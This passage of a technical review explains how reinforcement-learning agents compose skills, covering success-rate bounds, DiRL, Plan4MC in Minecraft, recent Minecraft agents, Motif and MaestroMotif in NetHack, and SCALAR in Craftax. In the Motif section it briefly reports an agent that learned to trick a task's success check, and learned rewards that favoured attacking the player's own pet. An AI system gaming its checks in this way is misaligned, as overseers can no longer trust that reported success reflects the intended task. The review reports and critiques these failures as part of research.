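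Checking every entry state is impossible in a large world. Even in their maze, Neary and colleagues estimated each skill's success rate from 300 runs starting in randomly chosen entry states. This measures an average and could miss a rare bad state. The average is also uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that they suggest using, gives a margin of about seven percentage points for 300 runs at 95% confidence, so an observed rate of 99% would show only that the average is at least about 92%. The predictions closely matched the measured success rates in the maze, which supports using the method for planning but does not establish the minimum success rate that the theorem requires.

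The designer can make the condition easier to meet by narrowing the exit states. In a version of the maze where the agent rolls a ball, a skill ends only when the ball is within half a metre of a set point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. The next skill then only has to work from a small range of starting states. A wood-collecting skill in Minecraft could similarly be required to end by day, with the agent in good health and near the table. This would make the skill harder to learn, but the next skill would not have to work from every state in which the agent might finish collecting wood.

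The agent also has to recognise that it has reached an exit state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but assumes that some mechanism detects when a skill is complete.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, avoid the worst-case condition by training each skill on the states that the earlier skills actually reach. Their method, DiRL, takes a task written in a small formal language that can express "achieve this", "while ensuring that", "then" and "or". It converts the task into a graph in which each edge is a skill with weight −log P, where P is the skill's success probability. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight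 has the highest product. A skill that succeeds 98% of the time has a weight of about 0.020. Five such skills in sequence have a total weight of 0.101, which gives a success probability of e^(−0.101), again 0.904.

DiRL trains and measures each skill from the states where the agent will use it, so P is now an average over those states. The product is therefore a valid lower bound for that path, apart from sampling error in the estimates. In a 16-room navigation task with five specifications of increasing length, DiRL learned all five, while none of the rival methods, including two based on reward machines, got beyond the second. DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the agent has already visited. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that where this is impossible, the agent could reach the state by running the earlier skills first.

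DiRL measures success rates along one particular path, which is a drawback for a skill library. If a designer retrains an earlier skill or reorders the skills, the later skills start from different states and their measured success rates may no longer apply. A minimum success rate over all entry states still applies after such changes. In a 2023 experiment, Neary and colleagues reused trained skills in a new environment and, before the agent had taken a step there, correctly predicted that the combination would meet its target.

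### What the guarantee covers

All these bounds apply to the specification as written, which may differ from what its author meant. In the pickaxe machine, for example, the agent's health has no effect unless the agent dies. The author can add a condition on health, but can only guard against dangers they think of, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not in general solve this problem.

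The event code can also be wrong. If the function for "stone in the inventory" also returned true for coal, u₃ could end without any stone, and a skill that mined only coal could meet its 98% requirement. If the last function also returned true for a wood pickaxe, the whole chain could meet its 90% bound without the agent making a stone one.

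## Plan4MC: hand-defined Minecraft skills ordered by graph search

In Neary and colleagues' maze, the planner could require skills that succeed 99% of the time. Skills learned from Minecraft's images are much less reliable. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Plan4MC, an agent built from skills that mostly fail more than half the time. To compensate, the agent makes a new plan after every skill.

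Yuan and colleagues divide skills into three kinds:

| | Finding | Manipulation | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | find a tree | harvest a log | craft planks |
| Precondition | none | target in sight, right tool in hand | materials in the inventory, table or furnace nearby if the recipe needs one |
| Completion test | target within about three blocks | material in the inventory, or block placed nearby | item in the inventory |
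| Skill reward | new ground covered, progress towards a chosen spot | success, plus hints that depend on the skill | none |
| Training | deep Q-learning for walking, PPO for exploring | PPO | none |

Crafting needs no training because MineDojo, the Minecraft simulator they used, carries out a recipe as a single action.

### Why finding became a separate skill

On Minecraft's plains, the nearest tree is usually more than 20 blocks away. A policy that acts at random gets only about 5 blocks from its starting point in 500 steps, so an untrained wood-collecting policy rarely reaches one. Yuan and colleagues trained five skills with their targets at the usual distance and again with them closer. Success rates ranged from 0% to 40% at the usual distance and from 14% to 99% at the shorter one, with one skill rising from 0% to 44%.

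They therefore trained one exploration policy and used it to find every kind of target. It has two levels:

- The upper level sees where the agent has been and chooses the next spot to walk to. Its training area is a square of 110 by 110 blocks, divided into 121 cells, and it earns 1 point the first time the agent enters each cell.
- The lower level sees the game image and the chosen spot, and controls the agent's movements. Its reward is 10 times the distance gained towards the spot, plus smaller amounts for facing the right way and keeping its gaze level.

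Yuan and colleagues first trained the lower level for 500,000 steps to reach random spots 10 blocks away. They used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. They then froze the lower level and trained the upper level with PPO for a million steps.

To find a sheep, the agent explores until it detects one with the simulator's lidar, which reports what lies along a set of rays. The lower level then moves the agent to the sheep's position. The upper level does not receive the target as input, so it cannot head for places where sheep are likely to be, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the trained policy got about 26 blocks from its starting point in 1,000 steps, compared with 18 for a hand-written program that ran forward and turned at random.

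### How the manipulation skills learn

Each manipulation skill has its own policy, which trains with PPO and also learns to repeat its own best runs. It earns a reward for success and further intrinsic rewards, which Yuan and colleagues chose to suit the skill:

- **Milking, shearing and placing blocks.** MineCLIP, a pre-trained model that measures how well video matches text, compares the last 16 frames with a description of the skill and with 31 descriptions of other tasks. If p is the probability it gives to the right description, the reward is p − 1/32, or 0 if that is negative. The agent thus earns nothing for a match no better than a random guess.
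- **Killing cows and sheep.** The agent receives the MineCLIP reward, a reward for getting closer to the animal than ever before in the episode, and 90 points for a hit with the animal in the centre of its view. An off-centre hit earns 1 point.
- **Harvesting logs and stone.** The agent earns points for approaching the block, 2 points for every step it spends within 1.5 blocks, and −2 for every step in which the lidar detects no such block.
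- **Mining ore.** One policy earns points for each new greatest depth and digs down. Another earns points for climbing back up.

The reward for logs also goes to an agent that stands beside a tree without chopping it, so the success reward has to be large enough to make chopping worthwhile. The depth rewards avoid this problem because moving up and down over the same ground sets no new depth record.

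In the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues gave most of these skills easy starting states by placing the targets nearby, within 10 blocks for milking and shearing and within 2 for killing animals. They also tried running the finding-skill first and training each manipulation skill from wherever the agent ended up, much as DiRL does. With this change, average success rose from 42% to 54% on tasks that begin with cutting trees, from 29% to 35% on stone tasks and from 32% to 38% on animal tasks, but fell from 27% to 20% on ore tasks. Harvesting logs became harder to learn, partly because the finding-skill often led the agent to trees it had already cut.

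### From skill descriptions to a plan

The selector works from a graph of what each skill needs and produces. Yuan and colleagues wrote a few example entries, explained the format to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and asked it for the rest. The entry for a stone pickaxe, for example, has three parts:

- it consumes 3 cobblestone (the block that mined stone yields) and 2 sticks;
- it requires a crafting table nearby, which it does not use up;
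- it produces 1 stone pickaxe.

Every item in an entry is the product of another skill, so the entries form a graph without loops. During play, Plan4MC plans with an ordinary depth-first search and no longer uses the language model. The search works backwards from the goal, adding a skill to the plan once the plan covers everything that skill needs. It tracks how many of each item the agent will hold at each point, including leftovers.

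Making a stone pickaxe is one of the evaluation tasks. For an agent that already has a wood pickaxe, the search runs as follows:

1. **Cobblestone.** The agent needs three and has none. Mining one requires a wood pickaxe, which it has, and uses up the condition "cobblestone nearby". The plan therefore contains "find cobblestone, mine cobblestone" three times, for a total of 6 steps.
2. **Sticks.** Two planks make four sticks, and one log makes four planks. The plan adds "find tree, harvest log, craft planks, craft sticks", which is 4 steps and leaves two planks over.
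3. **Table.** A crafting table takes four planks, so two are missing. The plan adds "find tree, harvest log, craft planks, craft table, place table", another 5 steps.
4. **Pickaxe.** The plan now covers every requirement and ends with "craft stone pickaxe".

The resulting plan has 16 steps and uses nine different skills, matching the totals that Yuan and colleagues list for this task. The table comes last because the search treats every finding or manipulation skill as moving the agent away from anything that was nearby, so a table placed before the trip for wood would no longer count as nearby.

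The agent executes only the first skill in the plan, for a limited number of steps. It then checks its inventory and what is nearby, and runs the search again from the new situation. After an attempt to mine cobblestone, for example, the new plan requires one fewer only if the attempt succeeded. In one episode, the agent failed to shear a sheep while making a bed, so the next plan began with finding a sheep again. The agent doesn't have to diagnose why a skill failed, but it also learns nothing from the failure.

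### Results on 40 tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on four groups of ten tasks, with 30 episodes per task. They compared it with four reduced or altered versions and with MineAgent, which trains a separate PPO policy on each whole task. The average success rates were:

| | Trees | Stone | Ores | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan4MC | 42% | 29% | 27% | 32% |
| half as much time per episode | 34% | 16% | 14% | 28% |
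| one fixed plan, stopping at the first failure | 18% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| ChatGPT choosing skills during play | 26% | 7% | 3% | 25% |
| no finding-skill | 19% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| MineAgent | 0% | 3% | 0% | 17% |

Replanning accounts for much of the result. During the tests, the skill for mining cobblestone succeeded 26% of the time, the one for harvesting logs 33%, and the one for placing blocks 77%. The stone pickaxe plan uses the cobblestone skill three times, the log skill twice and the placing skill once. Even if every search and recipe worked, a single pass through the plan would succeed 0.26³ × 0.33² × 0.77 ≈ 0.15% of the time. With replanning, Plan4MC made the pickaxe in 5 of 30 episodes (17%). With so few episodes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

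ChatGPT used the same trained skills and also received feedback after each one, so the gap between it and Plan4MC comes from which skills each chose. ChatGPT matched or beat the search on several short tasks, such as making a wooden sword, but did much worse on the stone and ore tasks, whose plans are mostly longer.

Without the finding-skill, the manipulation skills had to search for their targets themselves. The success rate fell from 71% to 7% for milking and from 33% to 5% for harvesting logs. Most of these skills had trained with their targets close by, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a single skill could learn both to search and to manipulate. Three ore tasks did slightly better without the finding-skill, although Yuan and colleagues write that removing it hurt every task. Plan4MC explores only the surface and has no finding-skill for underground ore, and differences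 of two episodes in 30 could easily be chance.

The plans average about 25 steps, and 25 of the 40 tasks need more than ten. Grouping the results by the length of the initial plan gives an uneven pattern:

| Steps in the plan | Tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 15 | 36% |
| 11–20 | 11 | 29% |
| 21–35 | 7 | 42% |
| 61–121 | 7 | 21% |

Tasks with 21 to 35 steps did best because the agent starts them with useful supplies. It made a cobblestone wall, a 23-step task that starts with ten logs, in 57% of episodes. The stone pickaxe takes only 16 steps, but the agent has to find both trees and stone. Blocks in the ore tasks also break ten times faster than normal. Plan length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty here, and the number of different things the agent has to find seems to matter more. Yuan and colleagues also found that, within three long tasks, success dropped most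 at the finding steps, especially for logs and cobblestone.

### What people supplied

Plan4MC learned all its skills in 7 million steps, without human demonstrations. MineAgent received 7 million steps for each task, and its training code performed the crafting actions for it. This comparison is strong evidence for the design as a whole, but the design included a lot of human help. Yuan and colleagues chose the skills, wrote the intrinsic rewards, reduced the set of actions and placed targets near the agent during training. They also used lidar to detect targets and, in the tests with animals, placed cows and sheep within 30 blocks.

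They also corrected the graph by hand. They checked 55 of ChatGPT's skill descriptions against a Minecraft database and found six mistakes. If such mistakes occurred at random, a plan that uses nine entries would avoid all of them only about a third of the time. Replanning cannot fix a wrong entry, because every new search uses the same graph. SCALAR, by contrast, revises its entries based on the observed effects of its agent's actions.

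### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Plan4MC's scores are now of historical interest, because its hardest tasks ended with iron tools, while later agents reach diamonds without a hand-written list of skills. Scientific American reported in 2025 that an agent called Dreamer, given rewards for intermediate steps, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes how its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. Dreamer 4 practised inside a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action.

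Other agents start from models that already handle images and text. *GROW* (2026) trained one of these models further with reinforcement learning and tested it on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. The resulting agent succeeded on 60% of embodied tasks (compared with 50% for the best earlier agents), 68% of tasks in the game's menus (compared with 39%) and 49% of combat tasks (compared with 39%).

The most advanced agents write programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon started in a random world on Easy difficulty and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They had no skill policies trained for Minecraft. They wrote 2,783 programs as they played and kept 42 helper functions for reuse, which formed a skill library of sorts. Voyager had stored skills as programs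 in 2023.

The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes two earlier dragon kills that relied on more preparation. A single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon in just under four hours on Normal difficulty, using 37 ready-made tools. Another system, which paired a planner with a model that selects actions, killed it in Peaceful mode in a world chosen in advance. Like Plan4MC, both separated choosing a step from carrying it out, but neither had to learn the steps by trial and error.

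Many of these tools also avoid the problem that Plan4MC's finding-skill addresses. The Gemini team controlled its players through Mineflayer, a programming library for Minecraft bots. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviCraft* that Mineflayer's block search covers the whole loaded part of the world, including ore that the agent has never seen. They built a version of such tools limited to what the agent has seen or touched. With it, three mid-sized language models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, compared with 76% to 94% with the usual access. The strongest model they tested reached a diamond in 72% of runs under the restriction.

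## MaestroMotif: NetHack skills rewarded by a language model's preferences

Yuan and colleagues designed the rewards for Plan4MC's skills by hand. In *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a person instead describes each NetHack skill in a few sentences, and a language model's judgments supply the reward. The method builds on an earlier one, Motif, which produces a single reward for playing NetHack well.

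### Motif: a reward learned from comparisons

NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages as captions. They recorded games played by agents at different stages of training, drew 500,000 pairs of screens, and showed both messages of each pair to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Llama 2 had to summarize what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two messages, and either choose the one that better fitted the goal of a high score, for instance from killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs, or answer "none".

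In one example, Llama 2 chose a message about a staircase up and a helmet over "It's solid stone." Its stated reason was that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads the other way. In another, it chose neither an empty message nor "It's solid stone."

A second, much smaller network, the reward model, then learns to give each message a number that agrees with these choices. Training minimizes the following loss:

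L(φ) = −E[ 1(y = 1) log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1(y = 2) log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1(y = none) log √( P(o₁ ≻ o₂) · P(o₂ ≻ o₁) ) ]

where P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp r(o₁) / ( exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂) ).

- o₁ and o₂ are the two observations in a pair, and y is the language model's answer.
- r(o) is the number that the reward model gives to observation o, and φ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights.
- P(o₁ ≻ o₂) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the language model prefers o₁.
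- 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the three terms counts for each pair.
- E is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to "You kill the newt!" and 0 to "It's solid stone." The predicted probability that the language model prefers the first message is then 88%. If the language model chose the first, the pair's loss is 0.13. If it chose the second, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the first reward and raises the second. If it answered "none", the loss is 1.13 and would reach its minimum of 0.69 if the two rewards were equal.

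The language model runs only before the agent starts to train, which reduces the computation needed. In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 72 GPU-hours to compare 100,000 pairs, a number of pairs sufficient to roughly reproduce most of their results. The agent then trains for two billion steps, and only the small reward model has to run at each one.

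Before the agent uses the reward, Motif adjusts it:

reward = 1( r(message) ≥ ε ) · r(message) / N(message)^β

The threshold ε is the median, so the lower half of the rewards becomes 0. N counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. With β = 3, the reward for a message falls to 1/8 of its first value on the second appearance and 1/27 on the third. Without this reduction, the agent got stuck trying to interact with armour and weapons, which its action set did not let it use.

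An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further, although in one task such a combination led the agent to trick the success check. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of the gain to rewards given in anticipation of progress. The message "The door opens." is among the most highly rewarded, even though opening a door achieves little by itself. The agent gets credit for opening the door before it finds anything behind it.

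*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses simpler prompts, and has the language model label individual NetHack messages as helpful or not. This removes the need to compare messages in pairs, but the labels do not rank one helpful message above another.

### Phase one: a reward model for each skill

MaestroMotif repeats this procedure once per skill, changing only the preference in the prompt. Klissarov, Henaff and their co-authors chose five skills:

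| Skill | What the language model should prefer |
|---|---|
| Discoverer | adventurous play on the current level, such as fighting monsters and finding gold or scrolls without dropping them; never changing level |
| Descender | going down the dungeon urgently; not staying on the same level, and still less going up |
| Ascender | going up a level; not staying on the same level, "no matter the consequences" |
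| Merchant | negotiating with shopkeepers and selling to them, with care not to steal |
| Worshipper | using altars, mainly to find out whether items are cursed or blessed and not to pray |

Every prompt also includes an instruction to refuse anything that angers the player's god.

Messages alone did not give enough context to distinguish five skills. The language model, now Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, therefore also sees the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how the observation has changed over the last 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, overall performance fell to almost 30% of the full method's. Leaving out the changes also lowered performance, since "hungry" means something different for a player who was full 100 steps ago than for one who was fainting. The pairs come from a Motif agent's games and from recordings of human players, which show situations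 the agent seldom reaches.

MaestroMotif sets a stricter reward threshold than Motif, counting only the top 15% of rewards, or the top 5% for the Discoverer. The skills train on these rewards alone, without the game score or any task reward.

### Phases two and three: code for starting, stopping and selecting

A reward model can guide a skill while it runs but does not determine when the skill should start or stop. In phase two, a larger Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, writes Python functions for starting and stopping. These correspond to I and β in the definition of an option. Only the Merchant and the Worshipper have preconditions. The starting function checks the characters and colours on the screen around the player for a shopkeeper or an altar, and it can also check how many items the player holds.

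The stopping function receives the name of the skill, how long it has run, the current and previous dungeon levels, and the two preconditions. If the agent comes across a shopkeeper or an altar, the current skill has to stop so that the selector can choose again. These inputs are enough to detect that the Descender has reached a new level, but not whether the Merchant has sold anything, so the Merchant's stopping rule can't check whether the skill has completed its task.

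In phase three, the same model writes the selector used during training. It is instructed to have the agent explore each of the first few levels fully, moving down to a maximum depth and then back up, and to interrupt this for shops and altars. The resulting program runs the Discoverer after every change of level, then the Descender or the Ascender, depending on the current direction.

First drafts of the program often failed to carry out the strategy, so the language model also writes a test that simulates 20 choices and prints the skill and dungeon level at each one. It then judges whether the printout matches the strategy and revises the program if not, up to three times. In the paper's example, every simulated call to the Descender or the Ascender succeeds. Such a test can catch faulty logic but cannot show what the program would do when a skill fails in the game.

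### Phase four: training the skills together

During training, PPO updates the current skill using that skill's reward. All five skills share one goal-conditioned policy, which takes a five-element one-hot vector identifying the current skill as an extra input.

When Klissarov and colleagues trained only one skill per episode, most of the skills failed to learn to maximise their own rewards, and overall performance dropped sharply. A Merchant trained alone starts far from any shop, so it must learn to explore and change levels before it can practise selling. When the skills alternate within an episode, the agent learns to explore and use stairs first, and these abilities then bring it to shops and altars. Nobody has to schedule this order, because the selector calls the Merchant only when its precondition holds. Yuan and colleagues had seen a related benefit in most of their Minecraft tasks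 when they trained manipulation skills from wherever the finding-skill ended.

Performance collapsed when each skill had its own output layer on top of a common network. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that frequently used skills dominated training at the expense of rare ones, since the selector calls the Discoverer almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper, but they did not test this explanation.

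### From a new instruction to a new program

After training, the skills stay fixed. For each new task, the language model writes another selector for the same five skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that this works well partly because the skills have meanings in ordinary language, which a language model can recombine.

One task, Discovery Hunger, requires the agent to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after becoming hungry, and then reach the oracle's level in the main dungeon. The entrance to the Mines is a staircase on level 2, 3 or 4, and the oracle is somewhere between levels 5 and 9. The printed program works as follows:

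1. **Find the Mines.** On the level with the entrance, the program calls the Descender. This level has two staircases down, and the program can't tell the skill which to take. If the agent arrives one level lower but still in the main dungeon, the program calls the Ascender to go back up for another attempt.
2. **Explore.** Once the agent is in the Mines, the program records that it has found them and calls the Discoverer.
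3. **Eat.** At the next choice, the program records that the agent has eaten and calls the Discoverer again.
4. **Reach the oracle.** The program uses a prepared routine to return to the main dungeon, then calls the Descender until level 9. The agent thus passes through the oracle's level wherever it is.

As step 1 shows, a program can retry and keep track of what the agent has already done, which a fixed sequence of skills cannot. But retrying helps only if the Descender does not take the same staircase every time.

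In step 3, the program mistakenly sets its record of eating to "true" before the agent has eaten anything, and it never checks for hunger. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the language model later writes code to read such values from the game, so the version that ran may have been correct. None of the five skill descriptions mentions eating, so the program relies on the Discoverer having learned to eat during training.

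Besides the instruction, the language model's prompt also contained a description of how the two parts of the dungeon connect, a directive to use the Discoverer to find food, and advice to head straight for the oracle afterwards. A person had therefore done some of the planning. Even so, a new program costs a few cents and takes less than a minute to generate, whereas the rival reinforcement-learning methods needed several GPU-days of training for each task.

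Zabounidis and colleagues object that methods of this kind usually commit to a plan in advance and do not refine it through interaction. MaestroMotif's selector reacts to the agent's position, but it stays the same even if its strategy turns out to be poor. Klissarov and colleagues agree that revising the selector during play could make it more robust.

### Results by type of task

The evaluation covers three types of task. Navigation tasks require the agent to reach a place, and composite tasks require it to complete several goals in order. Both are scored by success rate. Interaction tasks are scored by counting items, such as those the agent sells or whose price it learns from a shopkeeper.

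| Task | MaestroMotif | Language model acting directly | Motif, trained on the task | PPO with task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Navigation* | | | | |
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Oracle's level | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Interaction* | | | | |
| Transactions | 0.66 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Prices identified | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
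| Items identified as cursed or not | 1.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *Composite* | | | | |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

MaestroMotif's figures are averages over three rounds of skill training, with three generated programs for each round. Another method, which rewarded the agent when the game's text resembled the task description, reached 3% on the Gnomish Mines and 0% on everything else.

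In Golden Exit, the agent must move between the first three levels until it has 20 pieces of gold and 25 kills, then try to quit the game. In Level Up & Sell, it must gain experience on the first level, sell an item and survive another 300 steps. These absolute rates are low, partly because the tasks chain several goals together. The agent reached the Mines in 46% of episodes and the oracle's level in 29%. If these were independent, it would reach both in about 13% of episodes, and Discovery Hunger also requires it to eat between them.

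MaestroMotif received more human knowledge than the methods it was compared with, so Klissarov and colleagues gave two of them the same information in their prompts, including the skill descriptions and the generated code. On the Mines, the score of the language model acting directly rose from 0.1% to 0.3% and Motif's stayed at 9%, so the extra text doesn't explain the gap. The choice of skills may explain some of it, because the same researchers chose both the skills and the tasks, and the Merchant and the Worshipper correspond closely to the interaction tasks. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks will be impossible with any given set of skills. The language model's scores of zero date from 2024 and are poor evidence about current models.

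Agents trained to maximize NetHack's score also did badly, rarely completing any of the navigation or interaction tasks. An agent can score highly without making progress, for example by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters.

The selector performed clearly better across the tasks when a larger Llama model wrote it. Having the model write tests and revise its code improved performance significantly only for the 405-billion-parameter version.

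### What a person can check

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that human knowledge in the skill descriptions "may enhance safety and performance", even if the AI assistant is imperfect. Their experiments measure performance but not safety. The suggestion is plausible for the parts of the system that a person can read.

The descriptions are the easiest part to check. The Ascender's includes the phrase "no matter the consequences", which invites recklessness and which a careful reader might delete. The paper says the Discoverer's job includes survival, but the description behind its reward does not mention survival. A person can also read the code that starts, stops and selects skills, spot problems such as the premature record of eating, and add rules. For example, one extra condition could stop the selector from calling the Descender when the agent's health is low.

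The learned reward is much harder to check. The warning against stealing affects the Merchant's behaviour only through the language model's choices, the fitting of the reward model, the threshold and PPO, and it could be weakened at any of these stages. The threshold predictably weakens it by setting the bottom 85% of rewards to 0, so a theft that the reward model rates badly gets the same reward as most ordinary steps. Because there is no penalty for the theft, the Merchant could still learn to steal if stealing led to something with a higher reward.

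Experiments with Motif show how far a learned reward can depart from what its prompt suggests:

- **Long messages.** When Klissarov and colleagues ranked messages by their reward, they found a general bias towards longer ones, which nobody had asked for.
- **Attacks on pets.** A prompt that favoured combat, "for instance by killing monsters", also raised the ranking of a message about attacking the player's own dog.
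- **Sensitivity to wording.** Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced agents with completely different strategies in one task, although they made no significant difference to the game score.

Some of the evidence is favourable. Killing the pet raises the game score, and agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of cases. Agents trained with Motif's reward killed it in 33.4% of cases, although nobody had written a rule about pets. That second figure had a margin of about 25 percentage points either way, so the reward did not reliably stop agents from killing the pet.

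Ranking messages lets researchers partly inspect Motif's reward, and Klissarov and colleagues released a script that lists the top messages from each of an agent's episodes. The same check is harder for MaestroMotif, whose reward models respond to combinations of messages, statistics and recent changes. Observing the skills' behavior would be a more direct check. For instance, researchers could train the Merchant with and without the warning in its description and count its thefts to see whether the warning has any effect.

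## SCALAR: skill descriptions corrected by what the agent does

In Plan4MC, people had to correct the language model's skill descriptions by hand. In SCALAR, which Zabounidis and colleagues tested on Craftax, the language model corrects its own descriptions by comparing them with records of what the agent did. The model, GPT-5, works only between training runs, and calls to it cost a total of $2.83 for all the reported experiments.

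### What a description contains

Each skill has a list of preconditions, a list of positive effects (what the skill adds, such as a pickaxe) and a list of negative effects (what it uses up, such as wood). It also has code for a completion test, which returns true when the main positive effect is present, and a function for the skill reward.

Amounts can depend on n, the number of times the agent applies the skill. Mining n stone requires one wood pickaxe for any n, but the wood needed for n tables grows with n.

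GPT-5 starts from a written tutorial for the game. It lists the skills, works out what each one needs and consumes, and then writes the code. It is instructed to include preconditions that are useful but not strictly necessary, and to estimate slightly high when consumption is uncertain. A proposed skill goes into training only if existing skills can reach its preconditions and cannot already produce its result. For the goal of collecting a diamond, GPT-5 proposed 12 skills, and eight passed.

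### How the planner chains skills

The three lists follow the format of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, in which each possible step is an operator with preconditions and effects. A simplified operator for the iron pickaxe looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | 2 wood, 1 iron, crafting table nearby |
| Positive effect | iron pickaxe |
| Negative effects | 2 wood, 1 iron |

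The real recipe also needs coal and a furnace. SCALAR plans for this operator by working backwards from its preconditions, as Plan4MC does. Iron requires a stone pickaxe, so all the steps from wood to stone pickaxe come first.

The negative effects let the planner calculate the right amounts by recording what each step consumes. If placing a table uses 4 wood and making the pickaxe uses 2, the planner adds them and gets 6. A planner that looked only at preconditions might calculate 4, which is enough for either step alone but not for both.

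The agent no longer has a nearby table once it walks away, so SCALAR marks such effects as ephemeral and replaces them with the materials they require. The iron pickaxe's preconditions become 6 wood and 1 iron. Plan4MC handled the same problem by placing the table late in the plan, while SCALAR has the agent carry enough wood to place a table wherever it is.

### What the completion test leaves out

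The completion test checks only the positive effect. The iron-pickaxe skill succeeds as soon as the pickaxe is in the inventory, even if the agent is about to starve or used more wood than it needed. The planner uses the negative effects as predictions, but they don't constrain the policy.

The skill reward fills part of this gap. It is the change in whatever the skill is meant to produce, plus an optional bonus, with a weight of at most 0.01, for progress such as getting closer to a tree. The bonus turns negative when the agent moves away, so walking back and forth earns roughly nothing. The code template also penalizes lost health, but not hunger, thirst, tiredness or wasted materials. When a skill is trained alone on this reward, the agent therefore has little reason to save stone for a later skill or to finish well fed.

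### Carrying later rewards back

Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training skills in sequence and letting the rewards of later skills count towards earlier ones. PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected is called the action's advantage. In SCALAR, each skill has its own value estimate, and the calculation continues across the hand-off:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ V′(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

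Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

- V is the value estimate of the skill in control at step t.
- V′ is the value estimate of the skill in control at the next step. Within a skill, V′ and V are the same function. At a hand-off, V′ belongs to the next skill.
- δₜ measures how far the outcome of one step differed from what the agent expected.
- Aₜ is the advantage. It adds later differences with shrinking weights, set by the discount factor γ (0.99) and a second constant, λ (0.8).

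For example, an agent might use one skill to mine stone and then another to make a stone pickaxe. It can complete the first skill by mining either of two blocks, and it gets 1 point for the stone either way. One block is beside the crafting table, and removing the other opens a cave with a skeleton in it. Suppose the pickaxe skill's value estimate is 0.9 for the state beside the table and 0.2 for the state beside the cave. Suppose also that the stone skill's value estimate is 1.5 just before the choice, reflecting a mixture of the two outcomes in its training.

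| | Block beside the table | Block that opens the cave |
|---|---|---|
| Stone skill trained alone | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Trained in sequence | 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 1.5 ≈ 0.39 | 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 − 1.5 ≈ −0.30 |

When the stone skill trains alone, nothing follows its reward, so its value before the choice is 1 and training favors neither block. When the skills train in sequence, PPO makes the block beside the table more likely and the other less likely. If the agent then makes the pickaxe on its next action, for 1 point, that step adds a difference of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Weighted by 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79, this difference raises the advantage of the good choice from 0.39 to 0.47.

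Training in sequence removes the main cause of merely recursive optimality, in which each skill ignores whatever comes after it. In Dietterich's maze, the programmer had to know what each door was worth, whereas here that number comes from the next skill's value estimate. However, the stone skill adapts to the skill that followed it in training, so it may work less well when a different skill follows. None of the reported ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system) tests this link between skills by itself.

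Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment on when to move on to the next skill. SCALAR normally moves on once a skill succeeds 30% of the time, although one appendix gives the threshold as 80%. Varying the threshold between 10% and 50% made little difference to the final results for diamonds, the dungeon or the Gnomish Mines. But the agent killed eight orcs in about 30% of attempts with a 50% threshold, and in 15% to 20% with a 10% threshold. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent arriving in a better position and with its health better managed, neither of which a completion test checks.

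A 30% success threshold for each skill is far too low for a finished chain. To reach SCALAR's final 88% success rate for diamonds, each of eight consecutive skills would need to succeed about 98% of the time, so the earlier skills must become much more reliable after the agent moves on.

### Trajectory analysis

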